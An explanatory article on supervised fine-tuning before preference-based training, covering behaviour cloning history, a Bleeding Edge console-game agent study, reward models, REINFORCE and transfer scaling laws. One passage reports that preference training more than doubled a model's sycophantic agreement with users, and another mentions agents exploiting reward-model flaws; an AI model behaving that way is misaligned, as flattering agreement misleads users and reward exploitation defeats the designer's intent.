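# Fine-tuning pre-trained models on demonstrations before preference-based alignment of agents

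## What the stage is and where it sits in alignment

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model pre-trained on a very large and mixed body of data and continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples of the behaviour they want. This stage normally comes after pre-training and before any training on people's preferences between the model's outputs. Chatbots go through it, and so do some agents that play video games. It is part of alignment, which here means only getting a system to behave the way its designer intends. The designer is whoever decides how the agent should behave and supplies or selects the examples and preferences that train it.

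Chatbots and game-playing agents can share a training procedure because they have much in common, despite their different outputs. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared the two step by step, then applied the full language-model procedure to an agent in a console game.

### Policies and how they learn

A policy is a model that maps what an agent has observed to a probability for each action it could take next. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The kettle is", a trained policy might put much of its probability on "boiling", some on "on" and almost none on "Tuesday". To write a response, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a game-playing policy, the observations are the last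 few seconds of screen images and the actions are button presses and joystick positions. After each action, the game supplies the next image.

Most such policies today are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and computes how much weight each element should have in the network's representation of every other element. This lets the model pick up dependencies between distant parts of a text, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It also helps in games, where a single frame rarely shows what happened a second ago.

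Pre-training adjusts the network to give high probability to whatever came next in the data. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word of a web page, or the next button a player pressed in a recording, serves as the right answer. The trained network is the base policy.

Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of adjustment to demonstrations, which are recordings of the wanted behaviour that include both observations and actions. For language models, the equivalent is instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses. Researchers in robotics and games call this kind of imitation behaviour cloning, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, treat the fine-tuning of language models as closely related to it. Strictly speaking, pre-training on human play is behaviour cloning too. The two stages differ in whose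 behaviour is in the data, and Jelley and colleagues use the same loss for both.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more probable. The policy learns from its own outputs, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns from other people's. Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the policy at least sometimes produces.

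A reward is easy to define for winning at Go, but much harder to define for giving a tactful answer or being a computer-controlled teammate that is fun to play alongside. In those cases, people can give preference comparisons instead, judging which of two rollouts is better. A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment, or one sampled response. Developers then train a reward model on these judgements, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rollouts' scores into the probability that people will prefer one to the other. The reward model can then score rollouts that no person has looked at.

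### The order of the stages

These pieces fit together into a sequence of six steps, which runs in parallel for the two kinds of agent.

| Step | Language model | Game-playing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-train | Predict the next token in web text and books | Predict the next controller input in recorded human play |
| 2. Fine-tune on demonstrations | Imitate good responses to requests | Imitate selected recordings of the task, or the designer's own play |
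| 3. Sample rollouts | Generate several responses to one prompt | Run the agent several times from one starting point |
| 4. Collect preferences | Labellers compare the responses | The designer compares the recorded runs |
| 5. Train a reward model | Learn to score a response | Learn to score a run |
| 6. Optimise the policy | Reinforce high-scoring responses | Reinforce high-scoring play |

The fine-tuned policy from step 2 is used throughout the later steps. It produces the rollouts that people compare. Developers often build the reward model from its network too, replacing the layer that outputs action probabilities with one that outputs a single number. In step 6, reinforcement learning aims to improve the policy, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned version. Liu and colleagues describe how this penalty discourages the agent from exploiting flaws in the reward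 model. A weakness introduced at step 2 can therefore affect the finished agent in several ways.

In practice, developers repeat parts of the sequence. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They noted that developers can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy and use them to train a new reward model and policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the preference steps as an ongoing process in production systems, where developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

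### Why the second stage of training is the first stage of alignment

Ouyang and colleagues label supervised fine-tuning "Step 1" and treat the pre-trained model, GPT-3, as already available. This numbering makes sense because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, which is why they call next-token prediction misaligned. Designers can influence pre-training by filtering the data, and a few researchers have removed documents to make a model less harmful. But supervised fine-tuning is normally the first stage that trains the agent directly on someone's judgement of what it should do. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of particular labellers and researchers, not to human values in general.

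Pre-training teaches an agent to imitate all the players in its data, including those whose behaviour is unwanted, and fine-tuning addresses this problem. Suppose that, of a thousand recorded players who reach the same crossroads, 600 go straight on, 250 turn left and 150 wander around because they are new to the game. The best prediction is 60%, 25% and 15%, and an agent that samples from it will wander around roughly one time in seven. More data and a bigger network would only make the agent imitate this mix more accurately. Jelley and colleagues point out that a base policy inevitably picks up the habits of novices and malicious players. In the console game they studied, the base agent headed for each of three possible destinations in roughly the same proportions as human players.

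A base language model continues text of every kind. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions, as an exam paper would. Ouyang and colleagues list other failures of such models, including making up facts, producing toxic text and failing to follow the instruction. Their results also suggest that GPT-3 already had much of the ability it seemed to lack. When they put a few worked examples into its prompt, the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%. Examples in the prompt recover some of the wanted behaviour, but only for that request, whereas fine-tuning changes the policy itself.

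### What demonstrations convey and what comparisons add

The most basic reason for putting demonstrations first seems to be that they can teach a policy things it would seldom do on its own, such as following a route across a map or using the format of a good summary. A demonstration shows every action from start to finish, while a single comparison gives one bit of information about two complete runs that the policy must already be able to produce. If an agent never leaves its starting area, comparing its runs will not teach it the route across the map.

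Comparisons become useful once the policy is competent and can do the task in several ways. For example, it might give a correct answer curtly or kindly, or reach a goal by several routes when the designer wants only one. Demonstrations are poorly suited to teaching these preferences. Liu and colleagues observe that good responses are expensive to write, that a fixed set of them does not adapt when the designer's criteria change, and that qualities like tone, harmlessness or creativity rarely have one correct answer to imitate. People often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. A dataset of only good examples also gives the policy no direct signal about what to avoid.

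The division of labour is not strict. A designer with enough clean recordings of exactly the desired style could teach it by imitation alone, and for a narrow task this may take fewer resources. Jelley and colleagues justify the preference steps partly by arguing that enough clean recordings may be impossible to get.

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone in about 73% of comparisons. This figure slightly overstates the benefit of comparisons as a form of feedback, because the steps after demonstration fine-tuning also used more prompts. Preference training can also make a model's behaviour worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled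 during the preference training that followed supervised fine-tuning.

### Origins

Behaviour cloning is the oldest part of the sequence. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a small neural network, trained on simulated roads, that chose a steering direction from camera and laser range finder images. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reported that about five minutes of a human driver's steering were enough to train the network to drive a converted van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in the training data. The paper also identified a problem that behaviour cloning still has. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back there after a mistake. Pomerleau addressed this by shifting each camera image sideways by different amounts to make 14 extra images,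 and correcting the steering direction for each one.

Pre-training on text followed by fine-tuning came into its modern form in 2018 with OpenAI's GPT-1. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it separately on labelled datasets for tasks such as question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, and three passes through the labelled data were enough for most tasks. The researchers fine-tuned for accuracy on each task and did not try to shape how the model treated a user.

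Game research had meanwhile shown that reinforcement learning could improve a policy first trained by imitation. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy for the Go program AlphaGo on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning through self-play, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. However, the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search procedure. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because humans choose from a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

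AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, followed the same order in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitating human replays alone put the agent above 84% of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. In a smaller experiment, they varied how the agent used human data and measured its strength on the Elo scale from chess. The agent reached 149 without any human data and 936 with imitation alone. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator reached 1,020, and adding a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices raised this to 1,400. Starting from the imitator thus accounted for most of the gain over using no human data, but without the penalty, reinforcement learning improved on the imitator by only 84 points.

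Unlike the sequence described here, AlphaGo and AlphaStar began by imitating human games, with no broader pre-training, and were rewarded for winning rather than for satisfying human preferences. InstructGPT combined pre-training, demonstrations and preference-based reward for general instruction-following. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts, the comparison set had 33,000, and the reinforcement learning step used another 31,000 without labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

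### The sequence in 2026

In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still describe modern language-model training as typically moving from supervised fine-tuning to reward modelling and then policy optimisation. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that developers usually apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning one after the other, though more and more of the work they surveyed mixes the two.

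The later steps have changed more than the early ones. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, places this step after supervised fine-tuning in the typical recipe. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

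Supervised fine-tuning datasets have also grown. They contained millions of tokens when InstructGPT was trained, and *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) puts the largest current ones at hundreds of billions. The phrase "a small set of demonstrations" therefore no longer accurately describes the data used for leading language models. It fits better where a designer adapts an existing model to one task or one style of play.

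Developers have trained game agents in a similar way. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Gamer. Its developers continued the pre-training of an existing model on about 2,400 hours of play, fine-tuned it on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in the game Honkai: Star Rail, and then used reinforcement learning. On two side quests held out of training, its success at verified milestones rose from 34.4% and 47.9% after continued pre-training to 80.0% and 83.6% after reinforcement learning. The gain reflects both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much came from the demonstrations. Gamer is a current example of fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but its reward came from checks in the game itself, not from preferences.

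## A worked example from a console game

Jelley and colleagues took one agent through all six steps and measured its behaviour throughout, so their study shows how fine-tuning on demonstrations helped the later steps and where it hindered them. They used Bleeding Edge, a 2020 Xbox game in which two teams of four players fight across a map of three islands.

At the start of a match, each player's character appears at one of four nearby spawn points on the team's launch island. The player then crosses the island to one of three jumppads, ramps that throw the character onto the main island. A good player makes this crossing in about ten seconds. The left, middle and right jumppads lead to different areas, so human players use all three, depending on where their opponents are. The designer in this study wants an agent that always takes the same jumppad.

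### The base policy

The policy receives only the images a player would see, ten per second and shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, with no map coordinates or other internal game data. At each step it outputs a complete gamepad state of 12 buttons and two joysticks, choosing one of 11 values for each joystick's horizontal position and one of 11 for its vertical position. If each button is either pressed or not, there are about 60 million possible combinations at each step. An agent that chooses among them at random rarely leaves the spawn area and never reaches a jumppad.

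For pre-training, Jelley and colleagues used replays of ordinary matches, which the game's servers had saved under the licence terms players accept. These came to 71,940 recordings of individual players, or 9,875 hours. The network was a transformer with 103 million parameters that could take in the last 32 images, a little over three seconds of play. It trained on the data for roughly one pass, learning to predict the player's next gamepad state.

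They then ran the base policy 1,000 times from random spawn points. It reached a jumppad in 56% of runs and favoured the middle one, as human players do.

A lack of skill probably does not explain all of the other 44%. Jelley and colleagues suspect distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the policy acts. The recordings covered 13 characters, some with altered costumes, whereas the test used only the default version of a character called Ninja. Each test run also began with no earlier images for the policy to use, while in the recordings a spawn animation and previous play came first. Some of the failed runs may just have been too slow. The rollouts the researchers later collected by the same procedure lasted at most 100 steps, or ten seconds. If that limit applied here too, an agent that wandered before heading for a jumppad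 would have counted as a failure.

### Fine-tuning on 300 trajectories

For demonstrations, Jelley and colleagues picked 300 successful trajectories from the pre-training data, 100 for each jumppad. Each trajectory featured Ninja and ended when the player reached the jumppad. At about ten seconds each, they total roughly 50 minutes of play, or about 1/12,000 of the pre-training data.

The fine-tuned policy reached a jumppad in 89% of runs. Its successes were also more evenly split among the three jumppads, as expected from the balanced data.

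Fine-tuning therefore cut failures from 44% to 11% using only recordings already in the pre-training set. Direct runs by Ninja went from a tiny fraction of the data to all of it. The study does not separate two possible causes of the improvement. The selected trajectories showed the policy what to do, but they also shared the conditions of the test, with the same character at the same point in the match. Fine-tuning on unselected Ninja recordings would have shown how much of the improvement came from the shared conditions alone.

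The remaining 11% failed even though every demonstration succeeded. Jelley and colleagues attribute such failures to a known weakness of imitation, in which small errors accumulate until the policy reaches situations absent from its demonstrations. A policy can therefore predict recorded actions about as accurately as it ever will and still fail when it plays.

### Training from scratch on the same data

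To test whether the 300 trajectories alone would have been enough, Jelley and colleagues trained an identical network on them from random starting weights. It failed to reach any jumppad in about 20% of runs, compared with about 10% for the pre-trained network. Its destinations also varied much less. A third of the demonstrations went to the left jumppad, but the network trained from scratch reached it in fewer than 10% of runs, compared with over 30% for the pre-trained network.

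The two policies also behaved differently after a mistake. Jelley, Cao and colleagues show them side by side on the study's web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*. The pre-trained policy misses a jumppad, hits the wall behind it, turns round and goes back. The policy trained from scratch also misses, but then keeps running into the wall. The demonstrations all went straight to a jumppad, so they never showed that wall or any turning back, and moving forward was usually the right action in them. The recovery must have come from pre-training. Pomerleau had to create examples of recovery by shifting camera images sideways, but thousands of hours of ordinary play probably include many examples of players hitting walls and turning round.

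The researchers acknowledge that this is an anecdote, and they do not count how often each policy recovered. Some later developers have deliberately included recoveries in their training data. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on imitating play in the shooter Quake, describes a game policy called P2P whose training data included human correction trajectories, which made up less than 1% of its annotated data.

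The comparison may exaggerate the value of pre-training, because Jelley and colleagues do not report tuning the from-scratch training separately. They reused the fine-tuning procedure but ran it for 20,000 updates instead of 1,500, until the loss seemed to converge. Its learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment to the weights) was one millionth, a hundred times smaller than in pre-training. Such a low rate suits a network that already works and needs only slight changes. For a network that starts from random weights, researchers would normally try several higher rates and keep the best. With a very low learning rate, the loss can flatten out above the lowest value the network could reach, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed some of the gap.

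Luck in the test runs is a less likely explanation, because with 1,000 runs for each policy, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points. However, the paper gives only one result for each kind of policy and no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from pre-training in a later and larger comparison. The team pre-trained a policy on 40,000 hours of internet videos of more than 1,000 games, leaving out one game, and then fine-tuned it on that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch with the same data and the same amount of compute. The pre-trained policy's task-completion rate was 10% higher on average, in relative terms. With only 30 hours of play from the new game, the advantage reached 52% on one type of task. On the same relative scale, the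 gain in Bleeding Edge was about 11%. The two figures are not closely comparable, since 30 hours is about 36 times as much fine-tuning data as Jelley and colleagues had, but they suggest that the Bleeding Edge result is not due to one badly trained baseline. Jelley and colleagues connect their result with earlier findings that pre-training language models had much the same effect as using a larger fine-tuning dataset.

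They also trained smaller networks, with 4 million and 25 million parameters, from scratch on the 300 trajectories. Both failed more often than the full-sized network, so a smaller network was not better even with so little data. They did not try networks with more than 103 million parameters, because a larger network takes longer to choose each action and the agent has to keep up with the game.

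### From rollouts to a reward model

The fine-tuned policy now succeeded in most runs, but it did not favor the designer's jumppad. Jelley and colleagues collected 2,400 rollouts from the policy, using 1,000 to train a reward model and 1,400 to test it.

The researchers generated preferences between these rollouts by a rule, without human judges. A run that reached the target jumppad ranked above one that reached a different jumppad, which ranked above one that reached none. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher. This let the researchers vary the number of comparisons freely, because M rollouts can supply up to M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Fifteen rollouts are enough for 105 comparisons, and 1,000 give about 500,000.

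The reward model used the fine-tuned policy's transformer, with its weights unchanged, to compute 1,024 numbers at each step of a trajectory. A small new network reduced these to three numbers per step and then combined all the steps into a single score.

The researchers trained the reward model using the Bradley-Terry model. If two rollouts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that A wins is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summed over all pairs. Simulated preferences never contradict one another, so a model that ranks every pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores. The researchers added a small penalty to prevent this. The formula also depends only on score differences, which leaves the scores without a fixed scale,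 so the researchers rescaled them after training to run from 0 to 1. They call this rescaling crucial and often overlooked.

With only about 100 comparisons, the reward model picked the right winner in over 90% of the test pairs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could provide that many judgements in under an hour. If the comparisons come from 15 rollouts, they contain even less information than their number suggests, because forty-odd well-chosen comparisons would be enough to rank all 15 and so determine the remaining pairs. However, a person's judgements would sometimes be wrong or inconsistent, unlike the rule's labels.

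To test whether the policy's representations were useful, the researchers trained a second reward model that received a fixed random summary of each image instead. It did worse at every number of comparisons. This is good evidence that imitation learning had produced something useful for judging behaviour, but part of the advantage may have come from seeing movement, because the policy's transformer takes in about three seconds of play at a time while the random summary covers a single image. A randomly initialised transformer would have been a fairer baseline.

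### Why the agent learned to go left but not right

In the final step, the agent played 9,600 more runs, about a day of game time, and the reward model scored each one. Jelley and colleagues used REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. Its loss for a run is −r × Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, …), where r is the run's score and the sum covers the log-probability of every action the agent took. Each update pushes up the probability of all the actions in a run in proportion to the run's score, so a run that scores 0.9 has nine times the weight of one that scores 0.1.

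The researchers made 600 updates, each based on 16 runs. They changed only the small output network that follows the transformer, to preserve what the rest had learned in pre-training. They also tried the usual penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned policy and found it unnecessary, probably because most of the network was already frozen.

With the left jumppad as the target, every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons, was good enough to make the agent go left consistently. Better reward models generally gave better results, and the agent needed most of the day to become consistent. With the right jumppad as the target, the agent had only reached a success rate of about 40% after the same amount of training.

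The two tasks look equally hard, so Jelley and colleagues re-examined the rollouts of the fine-tuned policy. The runs that reached the left jumppad had started fairly evenly from all four spawn points. Of the runs that reached the right jumppad, 84% had started from a single spawn point on the left, and only 1% from the two on the right.

From half of its starting positions, then, the policy almost never did what the designer wanted, so reinforcement learning had very little to strengthen. Suppose three in ten rollouts reached the right jumppad. Of a thousand rollouts, 300 would reach it, but only about three of those would come from the right-hand spawn points, where roughly 500 of the rollouts began. At that rate, the 4,800 training runs that started on the right would produce about 30 successes in the whole day, unless the policy improved. An agent that always succeeded from the left and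 never from the right would score 50%, so a result near 40% fits the explanation well.

The study does not establish what caused the gap. Jelley and colleagues balanced the demonstrations by jumppad but do not mention balancing them by spawn point. A dataset can contain 100 trajectories to the right jumppad with hardly any starting on the right-hand side, so the demonstrations' starting points would be the first thing to check.

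To test their explanation, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base policy, whose successful runs were more varied. It learned the two targets more evenly, with the left still slightly ahead, which supports the explanation. But it started with a lower success rate than the fine-tuned policy, improved more slowly and finished lower. The reward models may explain part of this shortfall, since they had learned from the fine-tuned policy's rollouts and may have been less reliable on the base policy's less direct runs.

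With reinforcement learning, the policy trained from scratch did much worse than the pre-trained policy at learning to go left, but better at learning to go right. These results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that pre-training does not protect a policy from gaps that appear in fine-tuning.

The same imbalance seems to have skewed one of the reward models. When the right jumppad was the target, the model that used random image summaries became less accurate with more comparisons and ended near 20%, far worse than guessing. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to favour short runs from the spawn point where most successful runs to the right jumppad began. The reward model built on the policy did not have this problem.

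### Preference fine-tuning

As a remedy, the researchers added a stage between the reward model and reinforcement learning, which they call preference fine-tuning. They scored the rollouts that had trained the reward model, kept the top 20% and trained the policy to imitate them. This is behaviour cloning again, with the agent's own best runs as the demonstrations. Starting with 1,000 rollouts leaves 200 runs to copy, but starting with 15 leaves only three.

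The extra stage of preference fine-tuning improved results with every reward model. Training for the right jumppad had stalled without it, but with it the agent went right almost every time after the same one day of reinforcement learning.

The reason this worked from the right-hand spawn points is unclear. If only 1% of the right-going runs began there, the best 200 rollouts would have included about two of them, giving the policy very few examples of the missing route to copy. More likely, imitating 200 right-going runs made the policy head for the right jumppad more often from anywhere, which produced enough successes for reinforcement learning to build on. Jelley and colleagues say only that the stage makes the agent produce more of the rewarded behaviour before reinforcement learning.

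They compare it to a single round of Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a 2023 method for language models. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as common in later-stage training and summarises the loop as generating rollouts, scoring them, training on the good ones and repeating with the new policy. A related method, RAFT, works in almost the same way, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). *Beyond Human Data* (2023) gives the loop a mathematical basis by treating a high reward as an event whose probability training should maximise. Sampling and filtering estimate which outputs lead to that event, and fine-tuning makes those outputs more likely.

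Filtering by reward also keeps lucky successes. *Don't lie to your friends* addresses this weakness by first identifying action sequences that reliably earn a good reward, then choosing rollouts that follow them. In Bleeding Edge, an agent might reach the right jumppad by accident, but the preference for shorter runs would push most such cases down the ranking.

*ReST-RL* (2025) combines filtering with reinforcement learning more closely. It keeps only the beginning of a successful output, has the model generate a new ending, and applies reinforcement learning to that ending. The model can then explore from a promising position without copying the rest of an old answer.

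The stages after pre-training were cheap, as the settings show.

| Stage | Training data | Learning rate | Updates | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9,875 hours of play | 0.0001 | About one pass through the data | 8 GPUs for about 4 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 trajectories | 0.000001 | 1,500 | 4 GPUs for under an hour |
| Preference fine-tuning | Top 20% of scored rollouts | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 4 GPUs for under an hour |
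| Reinforcement learning | 9,600 new rollouts | 0.0001 | 600 | One 2-GPU machine for about a day |

Reinforcement learning took the longest of the last three because the game has to run in real time to draw its images. An extra hour of imitation that saves hours of play is therefore worthwhile, and would be more so in a game where each run lasts ten minutes.

### How far the example carries

The study covers only one ten-second task in one game. In a December 2025 revision, Jelley and colleagues recast it as a position paper arguing that developers should train agents the way they train language models, and described the experiment as a proof of concept.

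The simulated preferences make the task easier than the cases that motivate preference training. A designer who can write a rule for ranking runs could use that rule as the reward and would not need a reward model. Simulated preferences were still useful for testing the steps, because the rule gives an exact standard to measure against. But the 90% accuracy from 100 comparisons is weak evidence of how many judgements a designer would need to teach an agent to be a considerate teammate, a task where two people might disagree about the same run.

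The demonstrations also came from existing logs rather than from a designer. This works only when players already do what the designer wants and someone can find the recordings. A designer who wants a new style of play would have to perform it, and would probably produce fewer, less varied examples. Fine-tuning would then have to teach behavior that is rare or absent in the pre-training data, which is harder than bringing out behavior already there.

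The researchers could also have fine-tuned only on the runs to the left jumppad, since the logs contained at least 100 clean ones, but they do not report trying this simpler method. Preference fine-tuning gives some idea of what would have happened, since it also trains the policy to imitate runs to a single target. It only partly produced the desired behavior, and reinforcement learning was still needed to make the agent reliable. For a task this simple, though, a designer might reasonably try the simpler method first.

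Few designers have 9,875 hours of recordings of their own game, and nobody has them for a game that is not yet out. Jelley and colleagues suggested pre-training on similar games instead, and Magne and colleagues have since shown that this can help with a game that was not in the pre-training data.

Developers are also applying the same order of training to longer tasks. *ZETA* (2026) describes an agent that plays a big-budget game. The agent starts from a model pre-trained on images and text, learns to predict gamepad controls from recorded play, and then trains on annotated trajectories. The annotations include a record of what the player has done so far and an instruction for the current stage, such as returning to a car dealership after recovering a car. From these, the policy learns when to continue with a plan, when to revise its reasoning, and when to request an update from a separate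 component called Brain.

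## Estimating how much demonstration data pre-training saves

In Bleeding Edge, the pre-trained network failed about half as often as an identical network trained from scratch on the same 300 trajectories. This comparison shows the difference in success for a fixed amount of data, but a designer deciding how many recordings to collect needs to know how many extra trajectories the from-scratch network would need to catch up. Closing a ten-point gap might take only a few dozen more recordings if that network is still improving quickly, but thousands if it has almost stopped improving.

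### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the saving in units of data. They pre-trained transformers of many sizes on 24 billion characters of English text and fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python code. They also trained transformers of the same sizes on Python alone. In every case, training continued until the loss on held-out code stopped improving.

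Suppose a pre-trained network reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. The results for networks trained from scratch show how many characters, D_E, a network of the same size needs to reach that loss without pre-training. The difference, D_T = D_E − D_F, is the effective data transferred, meaning the amount of extra Python that pre-training replaced.

Hernandez and colleagues found that D_T followed a simple formula when fine-tuning data was scarce:

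D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

N is the number of parameters in the network, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. "Scarce" means no more than a tenth of the data that a network of that size would need to reach 99% of the performance it would have with unlimited data.

Dividing both sides by D_F gives the number of characters saved for each character of fine-tuning data:

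D_T / D_F = k × N^β / D_F^(1 − α)

For a network with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python (perhaps 8,000 lines), N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Pre-training has multiplied the effective data by about 475.

Hernandez and colleagues chart the same case and put the multiplier at about 1,000. They do not comment on the difference from the formula's estimate. The chart shows the measured curves for one network, while the formula is a compromise fitted to all the networks, so an error of this size at a single point is not surprising. The formula therefore gives only an order of magnitude.

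With ten times as much Python, the multiplier shrinks by a factor of 10^0.82, or about 6.6. The table shows the results for the same 40-million-parameter network and a second set of fitted values (k = 210,000, α = 0.096, β = 0.38) for networks pre-trained on half text and half non-Python code.

| Pre-training data | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) | Multiplier |
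|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| Text | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| Half text, half other code | 300,000 | 546 million | 1,820 |
| Half text, half other code | 3 million | 681 million | 227 |

The total saving keeps growing as the multiplier falls, but slowly. Ten times more fine-tuning data raises the effective data transferred from text by only about half, and doubling the data raises it by 13%. The first few examples therefore add far more to the saving than later ones. Since β is about twice α, making the network ten times larger raises the effective data transferred about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data.

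The choice of pre-training data matters most when there is very little fine-tuning data. According to the formula, including other programming languages in pre-training multiplies the data saved by 11 when fine-tuning on a single character of Python, but only by about 3 when fine-tuning on 3 million. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger benefit, and concluded that training on the target data itself is best where possible.

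They also checked whether stray Python in the English text could explain the results. The largest text-only models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their pre-training text had been Python, so they deliberately added that much. If stray code had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. The amount rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit must have come from text that was not Python.

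The law describes how well a network predicts code, so it can't be applied directly to minutes of play. Its constants depend on Python, counting in characters and the way these networks were trained. Hernandez and colleagues caution that they tested only one target and that the findings may not carry over to supervised tasks or reinforcement learning. An agent's success in a game can also change sharply while its prediction loss barely moves. The definition of D_T still applies, because it needs only two curves of performance against data. The general shape of the law may also carry over, with a large multiplier for the first demonstrations and a smaller one later.

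### Laws with a transfer gap

The formula above says nothing about how much pre-training a model has had. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, kept the model size fixed and varied the pre-training instead. Barnett took 15 checkpoints from the pre-training of a single model with 2.8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on small samples from five datasets. The results fit a law that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models in 2021:

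L = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

L is the loss on the new data after p steps of pre-training and fine-tuning on f examples. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The first term in the brackets shrinks as pre-training continues, but G, the transfer gap, does not. Only fine-tuning data can reduce the part of the loss that comes from G.

The gap was 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people in an invented universe, 1.31 for a statistics textbook, and only 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. By the end of pre-training, at 143,000 steps, the pre-training term for the encyclopedia had fallen to about 0.05. Unlimited further pre-training could then have removed only about 2% of the bracket, so the only way to improve much further was to collect more examples. For the mathematics papers, by the same calculation, further pre-training could have removed about 20%.

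A game designer faces a similar choice. A better base policy may save many demonstrations if the wanted behaviour resembles ordinary play, but the money is probably better spent on recording more demonstrations if the behaviour follows rules that appear nowhere else.

A small gap does not always mean that two kinds of data are similar. Barnett found a gap of only 0.55 for a domestic cat's genome, which has little in common with English. The gap is probably small because a genome looks almost random to a language model, so there is little to learn from any amount of data. The high value of E for the genome supports this explanation.

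The form of the law is also unsettled. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to results from small image models that adds separate terms for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data. Under that law, a new batch of examples reduces the error by the same amount however well pre-trained the model is, whereas under Barnett's it reduces the loss by less when the model is already well pre-trained. The two laws would lead to different budgets, and neither study included agents.

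### Why a pre-trained model needs fewer demonstrations

The usual explanation is that pre-training gives the network features it can reuse. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what to do from the demonstrations, and also what a wall looks like, how the camera moves and which pixels matter. A pre-trained network already represents most of this. As Barnett explains, theoretical work on transfer supports the idea that sharing a representation between tasks reduces the number of examples each new task needs.

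There is good evidence for this in games. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes nine networks pre-trained on different selections from 20 games to predict the next frame from the current one and the player's action. The researchers then adapted each network to five new games with 1,000 recorded transitions of human play. Before adaptation, none of the networks predicted more than 3% of frames exactly. Afterwards, those pre-trained on more games made fewer errors. Broad pre-training had evidently taught the networks something useful, but the benefit only showed once they had a little data from the new game. However, the researchers used only one pre-training run for each selection and had tuned the adaptation method on the same five games.

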